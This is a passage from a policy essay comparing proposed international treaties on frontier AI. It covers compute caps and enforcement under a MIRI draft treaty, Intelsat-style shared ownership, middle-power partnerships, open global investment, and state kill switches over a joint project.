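| Hegemony | One actor gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up | One state or company | The brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons |

Of these options, non-proliferation has the best historical record, but it would formally divide the world into states that have frontier AI and states that don't. An international monopoly would share control only if no state captured the institution, and hegemony is the outcome a treaty is supposed to prevent. The remaining option is verifiable limits, but Emery-Xu and colleagues list just over 40 arms control treaties since 1868 and find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. For instance, the powers that gave up biological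 weapons already had nuclear ones.

This is strong evidence that a treaty limiting frontier AI would be unusual, but weaker evidence that it is impossible. Few of those treaties dealt with anything as powerful as frontier AI may become. The rule is also hard to disprove, because one can find a substitute, after the fact, for almost any weapon that states agreed to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell which international arrangement is most feasible, and would not be surprised if an unprecedented technology led to unprecedented institutions. But they worry that even a cap that works at first could hold many competitors at a similar level, which could leave more of them within reach of a breakthrough and make it more likely that one of them cheats.

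### Working through the incentives

A self-interested state would sign a treaty if it expected to gain more from signing than from racing. Suppose a state believes it has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that it gets nothing if it loses. Racing is worth 70 to it on average, so it would reject a treaty that guaranteed it a share worth 50. A rival with the other 30% chance values the race at 30 and would accept the same share. This is consistent with China's position as the National Institute for Public Policy describes it. The institute suggests that China favours arms control on AI partly because it knows it is behind in several critical areas.

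Now suppose the race also carries a 20% chance of a disaster costing 200, which the treaty would remove. This risk lowers the value of racing by 40, from 70 to 30, so the state should sign. Racing would make sense again if the state's chance of winning rose to 90%, or if that chance stayed at 70% but the state came to believe the risk of disaster was below 10%.

A country can sign a treaty and still break it. Suppose a member can gain 40 by secretly training a model above the limit, and that if caught it keeps the gain but faces a penalty of 60. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected penalty is 30, so cheating leaves the member 10 better off on average. At 80%, the expected penalty is 48, and cheating leaves it 8 worse off. With these figures, the penalty deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above two in three.

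Sceptics can fairly object that superintelligence would be worth too much for penalties to deter cheating. If cheating gains a state 100, a penalty of 60 won't deter it even when detection is certain. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that arms control would be unstable because a state could break out of it too easily. The penalty might also never arrive. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that states usually keep agreements because the others can retaliate later, and that one violation involving AI this powerful could make retaliation impossible.

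This is the sceptics' best argument, but it assumes that other states find out too late. If they catch the cheater early enough to stop the project, the cheater suffers the penalty and loses the prize. With a prize of 100, a penalty of 60 and an 80% chance of early detection, cheating leaves a state 28 worse off on average. With a 50% chance, it leaves the state 20 better off. The time between the first visible signs of a project and a decisive lead is therefore at least as important as the size of the penalty.

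A lead in AI also might not be decisive. Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that advanced AI would make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed state. The defender could use decoys and find other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a country with a huge lead in AI would still have to bargain with nuclear powers such as China or Russia, though it might not have to bargain with countries that have no nuclear weapons, such as Kenya.

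The case against treaties depends on what a state believes about the AI race. A treaty is unlikely to restrain a state that is sure it will win, thinks disaster is improbable and expects to finish before anyone can stop it. A state that strongly doubts any one of these things may do better to sign and comply. But leaders may not weigh the outcomes by their country's interests, which strengthens the case against treaties. A president or chief executive who won the race would personally gain a great deal of power, while a disaster would harm everyone.

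### Whether fear of superintelligence changes the calculation

Supporters of a treaty mostly respond that the risk of disaster is far higher than governments realise. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, says that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the race to build such AI to suicide. It argues that leaders who understood the danger would keep to a ban for their own sake and help enforce it, with military force if necessary.

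Katzke and Futerman make this reply more precise. They think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will. Many people instead see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same, so even poor inspections might provide enough assurance.

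The result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a country would need better than even odds that the other side was complying before it complied itself. If it were 12, the country would race whatever it believed about the other side, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman defend the low figure by arguing that a race could provoke a war, end in a loss of control, or destroy democracy in the winning country. Those are serious dangers, but a government that thought it could manage them would assign a higher value to racing alone.

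Even a government that feared superintelligence might race to build it if it doubted that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, it builds. To change that decision, a treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

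If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies concedes that some state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a disaster with a loss of 200 lowers the expected value of racing by only 10, to 60, so the state turns down its treaty share of 50. Many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which is the break-even point in that example. A leader who accepted their estimate could still go either way, depending on how much worse than a loss of 200 extinction seemed. If the loss were 1,000, even a 5% risk would make signing the better choice.

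The nuclear comparisons are less reassuring than supporters suggest. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, but it built them in defiance of international law. Its leaders evidently thought they could own them without being destroyed by them, and a government might think the same about superintelligence. The book also cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A similar strike on the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so both would have to agree to limits out of shared fear before force could help stop anyone else.

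Chatham House thinks that durable rules may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating. An accident in which a lab briefly lost control of a dangerous system could spread fear quickly and make the race look worse to every government at once. A crisis that revealed one country to be far ahead would probably help less, since it would frighten all the others and give the leader another reason not to sign a treaty.

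## The case for a treaty that limits every developer

If a treaty stops every developer at the same limit, no one can use more advanced AI to dominate everyone else. Governments would only have to agree to hold all developers, including their own, to that limit. They could do this without agreeing on who should own superintelligence or how to share its profits.

Most people who draft such treaties are trying to prevent human extinction, and limiting domination is a side effect. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. If somebody could, they expect that power to rest with perhaps one to ten people,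 so a halt would guard against that danger too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives concentrated power as a reason for restraint. But a treaty designed for safety will not necessarily leave countries equal, and could prevent extinction while putting two governments in charge.

### The MIRI draft

Under Article I of the draft treaty, each member promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft sets limits on training compute. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval in advance and may use only methods on an approved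 list. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, although officials can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Members would presume that anyone who broke these limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

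Members would also have to gather their AI chips where inspectors can monitor them. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small laboratory could not do much computation undetected. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onwards, and the treaty's governing council could limit how many the world makes each year.

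The most unusual part is the restriction on research. Members would have to ban or supervise work on training general-purpose AI more efficiently, spreading training across many sites, and designing better AI chips. They would also track people with the relevant skills, roughly 5,000 of whom work at the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend the restriction by estimating that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to drop to about 5 after one year, below 2 after two, and a fifth of a single H100 after four, which is roughly one home computer. Governments would then have to choose between inspecting people's homes and giving up on the treaty.

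Limits on only some developers would not last long either. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Under the draft, members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stay out. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this, and cut off access to AI models, if necessary.

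Article XII allows a member to act against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member would start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

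Members can make that promise to one another, but a country that never signed has not agreed to let anyone bomb it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to armed attacks, and a training run is not one. They reply that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for a state to wait. Governments that share this fear may accept the argument, but others will see nuclear powers claiming a right to destroy their data centres.

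### Two simpler treaties

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, with regulation starting at 10²¹. This draft is much shorter and leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations. It is stricter in that members would have to ban possessing and using AI above the cap as well as developing it, which, taken literally, would have meant switching off GPT-4.

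The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, would let developers train models above a compute threshold, with no fixed cap, if they passed audits of their models, security and management. Public AI safety institutes would test these models during development, and governments would pause any project the institutes judged too risky.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
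|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | AI safety institutes decide |
| Above the threshold | No training | No training, possession or use | Training with audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Who changes the threshold | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | A future international agency, with yearly reviews by all members | AI safety institutes |
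| Response to violations | Sanctions, then force if necessary | Reports to the UN Security Council | Each government enforces the rules at home |

The conditional treaty would do the least to prevent domination. A company whose models passed every test could still reach superintelligence long before anyone else, and Scholefield and colleagues explicitly leave global inequality out of their scope. The most sensitive tests might also have to take place in the developer's own country, because a foreign institute might not get the access it needs. In that case, American officials would decide whether American models were safe enough to continue. The treaty does close a loophole in several earlier proposals, which would let a single international laboratory build above the line.

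### What a cap does to the gap

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would make the largest legal training run affordable for almost any government. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 400 H100s would reach the cap in about a month. Those chips cost around $12.5 million at 2025 prices. Staff, data and electricity would cost extra, but Chile or Kenya could probably still afford the run, and Google could not legally carry out a larger one.

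Existing models complicate this, because under the MIRI draft companies could keep running and selling the frontier models they had before the treaty, while followers could train only up to a limit that those models already exceed. Better methods would help the followers somewhat. If the threefold yearly gain is right, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 achieves about as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ did in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. A newcomer might therefore match the original GPT-4, though not the models that have replaced it. Open-weight models would also help, since followers could keep using them. Miotti's ban on possession would hold everyone to the same limit, but governments would struggle to persuade people who rely on these tools every day to accept it.

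Finke points out that developers can still make progress under a cap by improving their data and algorithms. Suppose a leader's methods are one year ahead of a follower's and it keeps them secret. With the same compute, its training run is worth three of the follower's. Without a cap, the leader might also use a hundred times as much compute, and its run would be worth 300 of the follower's. The cap removes most of that difference, but the advantage from better methods could last as long as the leader keeps finding new ones and nobody steals them. The research limits in the MIRI draft would slow the leader down, but they would also stop a follower from overtaking it by inventing better methods, which has traditionally been the best hope of a country with good scientists and little money.

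A limit on training also does not restrict how many copies of a finished model its owner can run. A company with a hundred times as many chips as its rival can run roughly a hundred times as many AI agents to design products or look for flaws in other people's software. If AI agents end up doing a large share of all work, this advantage in chips could matter more than having a slightly better model. The power to limit chip production might help, but Scher and colleagues intend it to stop a member from stockpiling chips for a sudden dash to superintelligence. They do not propose to even out the stocks that countries already have.

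### How the limits would end

Most supporters expect to lift the limits eventually, and a treaty that kept countries level for ten years could still end with one of them far ahead. Finke surveyed nine agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none had criteria for deciding when the whole treaty had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a single state that wants to leave.

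Finke therefore considers several "relaxation conditions" that would have to be met before members raised the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers would spend the final months preparing to race. Members could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents, though somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not want to let it make such an important decision.

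Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation works out the conditions and the members try to agree on them. If they fail, they can extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues set no end date and think the halt may have to last for decades. They suggest waiting until researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They add that world leaders may also want to require progress against the concentration of power.

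Whoever has the most chips when the limits end will have an advantage. Companies would keep buying chips under a cap because they would remain useful. If the distribution of AI compute that Epoch AI reports lasted and members abolished the cap overnight, American developers could together start training at about seven times the scale of Chinese ones, and everyone else would be further behind. Finke's five-year limit might encourage the United States to hold out for weak conditions, since the treaty would end without an agreement and the United States would regain its advantage.

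Raising the cap gradually, as Finke envisages, would reduce this advantage. The 400 chips that reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would need about ten months for 10²⁵ and eight years for 10²⁶. If members raised the cap in small steps, followers would have time to buy more chips before each step. But every tenfold increase in the cap would make keeping up ten times as expensive, so poorer countries would fall behind again after a step or two. To prevent that, members would have to share chips or models as well as limit them.

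A member that leaves early could gain the same advantage. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. If enforced, these terms would make withdrawal useless as a way to win the race. The other members could probably enforce them against Canada, but it is hard to imagine anyone forcing the United States to give up its chips. Finke's four-month notice period would let the country with the most chips start a huge training run eight months sooner.

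### Whether the treaty would fix a hierarchy

The main objection to these treaties is that they could make the present order permanent. *The perpetual technological cage*, a short essay on an online forum, argues that the first countries to develop superintelligence would make sure nobody else could follow. The nuclear powers did something similar when they kept their own weapons and created a treaty to deter others from acquiring them. The essay argues that a monopoly on superintelligence would be worse because it would be a monopoly on invention, which could hold back every other country forever. The argument assumes that developers can keep superintelligence under control, as its author acknowledges in a reply to a reader.

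The essay supports a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Its argument counts against limits when the two countries most likely to centralise AI power also control those limits. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. Together they could amend the treaty for everyone, while other members could only make recommendations.

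This would affect ordinary decisions. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, and both governments would receive information about the project. The Netherlands would need the consent of both before ASML could sell a chipmaking machine, even to another member. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would also need both votes, so only the United States and China could block inspections of their own territory. They would still spy on each other, but that would do little to reassure other countries such as Brazil. The two could also agree to lift the cap when only they had enough chips to benefit.

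One reply is that other countries would keep the AI they have now. Members could still run existing models, develop specialised AI and buy chips, with purchases approved by default. This largely answers the fear of losing access to chips, but not the fear of losing access to the best models, because no article requires their owners to keep selling them. The United States could have suspended foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026 just as easily with this treaty in force. A German ministry would be as exposed to such a decision as it is today, and Germany could no longer legally train a replacement on the same scale.

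The drafters modelled parts of their text on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they consider the comparison imperfect. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, describes that treaty as a bargain in which the nuclear states keep their weapons and the rest get nuclear power as compensation. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points to shortcomings in the analogy and likens the agreement to a defensive alliance between former rivals who face a common threat. The distinction is sound for superintelligence, which the United States and China would give up along with everyone else, but weaker for the models above the cap that American and Chinese companies already own. For those models, the bargain looks much like the nuclear one.

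Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse its new powers to track chips and researchers, and they suggest narrow legal authority and international oversight as safeguards. Their best reply is that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence with very little public control. If that is likely to happen soon, the reply succeeds, because two governments that can each veto lifting the cap are safer than one chief executive who answers to nobody. The reply is much less convincing to someone who expects superintelligence to take decades, or several developers to reach it at about the same time, because the treaty would concentrate power now to prevent a concentration that might never happen.

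Even if the reply succeeds, it does not explain why only two governments should be in charge. Scher and colleagues say that a small council can change the rules quickly and could later admit other states with leverage over AI. The Netherlands and South Korea would have a good claim to join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets nearly the same limits but shares control much more broadly. Each member would have one vote in a general conference. A 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, would take most decisions by majority. The permanent members could not raise the cap by themselves, and none of them could block an inspection alone. The treaty's agency would keep information about approved training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

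The hierarchy therefore comes mostly from the voting rules, which negotiators could rewrite without changing the cap. But the United States and China would then have to accept being outvoted on something they consider vital, and a treaty without them would restrain very little. The middle powers that supply chips and chipmaking machines would do best to demand seats on the council before they sign, because once the treaty is in force, the council will decide who may buy their machines, and they will have much less to bargain with.

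## The case for a treaty that shares ownership and access

Some supporters of an AI treaty accept that only a few companies will be able to build frontier AI. They would let development continue and use a treaty to spread ownership of the technology, votes over its development and the right to use it. A country can have any one of these without the others. A small shareholder earns profits but has almost no say over the company, and a customer of OpenAI has access without profits or votes. A treaty can therefore share profits or access while leaving control of AI almost unchanged.

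### How Intelsat worked

The main model for such a treaty is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, and one of their answers was a global satellite network. The United States had the technology and money to build it alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to involve other countries mainly for political reasons. American officials wanted influence in developing countries, and they feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system that served only rich countries.

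In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a satellite communications network with other countries. Two years later, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States had kept the talks away from the United Nations, where developing countries would probably have wanted one vote per country and the Soviet Union might have stalled them.

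Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls, and the formula also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. Forethought puts the initial American share of the votes at 60.1%. That share would shrink as new countries joined, but the agreements guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5%, so the other members could never pass anything the United States opposed.

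However, the other members could sometimes block the United States. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed 12.5% of the votes on top of its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so a united Europe could stop a proposal. But on some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of its three non-European allies, so Europe could block a proposal for longer only by winning over one of them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

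Members contributed capital and paid usage charges. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies could also win contracts in proportion to the country's investment if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

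In exchange for early control of Intelsat, the United States promised to renegotiate the terms later. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 and waited for better ones. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system. COMSAT handed over management to Intelsat by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional networks.

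In the early years the US had more power than its votes suggest, because Europe had no rocket of its own for launching large communications satellites until 1979. In 1965 the US government banned American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, so an unhappy European government could not simply leave and build a rival. France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974, after the new agreements had taken effect.

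Intelsat had a near-monopoly for over a decade. The United States let companies compete with it from 1984, and it became a private company in 2001. Its rules against price discrimination had helped poor countries, because when competition pushed prices down in rich countries, Intelsat had to lower them everywhere. After the Cold War ended, rich members had less reason to support this arrangement.

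The United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories for AI far more than it ever needed European satellite technology, so its allies could negotiate better terms now. But AI has more military uses than satellites do, and American export rules already kept military satellite technology from Intelsat. Frontier models may also help design their successors, which satellites cannot do, so the American lead in AI could grow. Forethought accepts that if the United States expected to get stronger, it would be less willing to give up influence later.

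### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the 1964 bargain to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train models outside it with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

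The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would get votes.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes, as its core idea, giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. The shared decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. They include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model or publish its weights, and what limits to place on how developers shape its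 behaviour, such as a ban on making it loyal to any single country or person.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7% for a two-thirds majority, and the other founders' 15% would be just enough. But company shares carry no votes, so the American percentage of the vote rises as companies buy more shares. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone. The only check left would be the requirement for the founders' agreement, which the United States could meet only if five of the other eight sided with it. The main proposal includes this requirement, but the draft treaty text attached to it does not, and Canada or Germany would be foolish to sign a treaty without it.

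Countries that stay out but remain in good standing would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and could trade in AI products. The project would divide half of their 10% of the profits equally among countries and half by population. Kenya would receive about 0.06% of the profits. On annual profits of $1 trillion, that would be around $600 million, or roughly $10 for each Kenyan. Board seats go only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so Kenya would have no seat unless it could afford to invest that much. Countries outside good standing would lose all AI-related trade. China could join and buy shares, but not as a founder. Taiwan would not be a founder either, and Forethought hopes that leaving it out of the founding group would make China more likely to join.

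The 1964 agreements were temporary, and the proposed AGI agreements would be too. Members would negotiate permanent ones within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's other members did well in their second negotiation because they had begun to catch up with the United States. With AGI, the second negotiation could come when the United States needed its partners least, so they should probably treat the temporary terms as permanent.

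### Chips and an allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that build on one another. Governments would first regulate frontier AI training at home. An international agency would set common standards and check that each government enforced them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met those standards. New chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a country could not easily stock up and then ignore the rules.

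This agreement would share compute without sharing ownership. Brazil could buy chips if it regulated its developers properly, but it would have no vote on what American companies built and no share of their profits. Belfield admits that countries might resent the divide between those that qualify and those that don't, as they do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China could in principle regain access to chips by accepting the standards, whereas existing export controls don't give it that option.

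The fourth institution is a joint project between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid towards a US-led project and received technology and aircraft partly according to their contribution. Allies could in theory have equal votes or votes weighted by funding, but Belfield expects the United States to reject any system in which the others could outvote it. The allies would more likely have a right to be consulted and the freedom to leave.

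Member countries might get better access if the project transferred its finished model to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt it and sell its use locally. A German hospital that used a copy running in Germany would have some protection against an order like the one that suspended foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, but it would still depend on the project for the next model. The United States would get the most from the project, companies would profit from taking part, and China would stay outside.

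### A partnership of middle powers

Allies could also threaten to build a project without the United States. Belfield considers this a second-best option, useful mainly as leverage. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that middle powers should actually build one, without the United States or China. Each new member would lower the cost of training for the rest. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and its computer cluster will cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, though staying at the frontier also requires constant experiments and a new cluster every few years.

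The partnership would start with far less computing power than the United States. By Abecassis and colleagues' count, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five large AI data centres with over 100,000 chips each, which would help a great deal if they all opened on time. Abecassis and colleagues also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California years ago, whom the partnership would have to persuade to return.

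Relying on open-weight models would be much cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues object that governments may stop companies from publishing the strongest models once these become dangerous enough, and that some licences restrict military use. Their partnership would guarantee its members access to a model they owned. Abecassis and colleagues leave the voting rules and the division of profits to the founders, which could cause trouble later if France or Germany paid for most of the chips and expected most of the votes. The partnership would also need American chips, so the United States could still slow it down. It would not require anyone else to stop training models, so if it succeeded, there would be one more frontier developer.

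### Open global investment

Under a model known as open global investment, countries would share AI through ownership of the companies that make it. One or more of these companies, probably American, would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. A treaty could reinforce these promises, but investors would be protected mainly by ordinary property law, which they already trust. Governments could also start much sooner than if they had to design a new organisation.

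Supporters compare open investment with a project owned by the US government. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so everyone else would own nothing. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. For a national project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. For share ownership worldwide it is perhaps 0.90–0.92. Open investment is slightly more equal by this measure, but most people in Kenya could afford very few shares. Taxes on profits and dividends would spread the money somewhat further.

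Owning shares may also give investors little control. Outsiders could buy most of Anthropic, for example, and still lose every general vote to its founders. Shares would not protect access either. If the US government banned exports, foreign investors in an American AI company would still own part of its profits but would have no right to use its models.

| Plan | Who votes | Who profits | Who gets access | Who is left out |
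|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Member countries by investment, with 52% of equity for the United States | Investors, with 10% for countries in good standing | Members, with restricted access for countries in good standing | Countries that train frontier models without permission |
| Secure Chips Agreement | No shared votes on AI development | Each company keeps its own profits | Approved countries can buy chips | Countries that fail the agency's checks |
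| Allied partnership | The United States, after consulting allies | Companies and members, on terms they negotiate | Members, with the United States first | China and other rivals |
| Middle-power partnership | Founders choose the rules | Members, equally or by contribution | Members | The United States and China |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes of share | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | Customers, if the host government allows exports | People and countries with little to invest |

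### When the joint project becomes the centre

A joint project can become the single centre of power that its members wanted to avoid. Belfield's partnership would get first claim on the best chips, and later perhaps all of them, so private developers would have to join it or fall behind. Belfield concedes that this would take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Open global investment carries the same risk if the host government picks one company, lets it buy its competitors and keeps chips from the rest. A version with several companies would avoid this.

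Forethought's proposed project would have a monopoly, at least for a while, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. Forethought also tells American readers that the United States would gain by "creating a monopoly on the development of AGI which it largely controls". Yet one of Forethought's main hesitations about the plan is that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved very quickly, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* discusses.

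Forethought defends the proposal by arguing that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them. Each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards, and a leader who wanted to become a dictator would need help from the leaders of other members, most of whom do not share that ambition. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is a project run by the US government alone, but less so if it is the present market, with several companies in the leading group. Intelsat for AGI would give Canada and Japan more say, but it would also remove their choice of supplier.

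Safeguards inside a monopoly are also easier to abandon than competition is. In its earlier work on a single Western project, Forethought suggests that the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But the project could withdraw that permission and lose very little, whereas a company in a competitive market loses customers if it stops selling its best model.

### Whether the members could switch it off

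Multi-sovereign deterrence is a proposal to solve this problem by giving member states their own power to halt the project. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute in a few closely monitored places and supervise all advanced AI development there. It could cut off a member that misused AI. The members could vote to pause development against the organisation's wishes, and a minority of perhaps 30% could shut down the chips remotely. As a last resort, a state with suitable missiles could destroy a data centre, so the organisation would build them far from any city. Supporters argue that competition between states will concentrate power anyway, so it is safer to concentrate it in a project that many governments can halt.

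Forethought's project has a milder version of the same protection. Half of its compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

These powers would probably work against Germany, which could not replace the project's compute from its own stock. They would be less likely to work against the United States. Suppose it seized the half of the project's compute on its territory, and its partners shut down the rest. If the compute needed for a given model falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States could make up for the lost half in less than eight months. It might not have to wait, because it could also take over private data centres, and most of the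 world's AI compute is in the United States.

The kill switches would have to withstand tampering by American engineers with physical access to the machines, many of which would run American-designed chips. Encryption has a similar weakness, because the project must decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy it. Better hardware could make both attacks harder, but the partners would need to trust the hardware before they contributed money and chips.

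The remaining option is force, which supporters of multi-sovereign deterrence say a country such as France would use only after warnings, trade restrictions and sabotage had failed. They argue that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons because France could retaliate. A French president might still prefer American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The Netherlands and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, so the power to stop the strongest member without help would belong mostly to the few states that do.

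A right to halt the project also doesn't let members force it to share anything. If the United States kept the best model for itself, its partners could threaten to halt the project, but a halt would end their own access and profits. It would harm them more as their hospitals and companies came to depend on the project. A low threshold for a halt creates the opposite problem, since 30% of the members could threaten one to force concessions from the rest.

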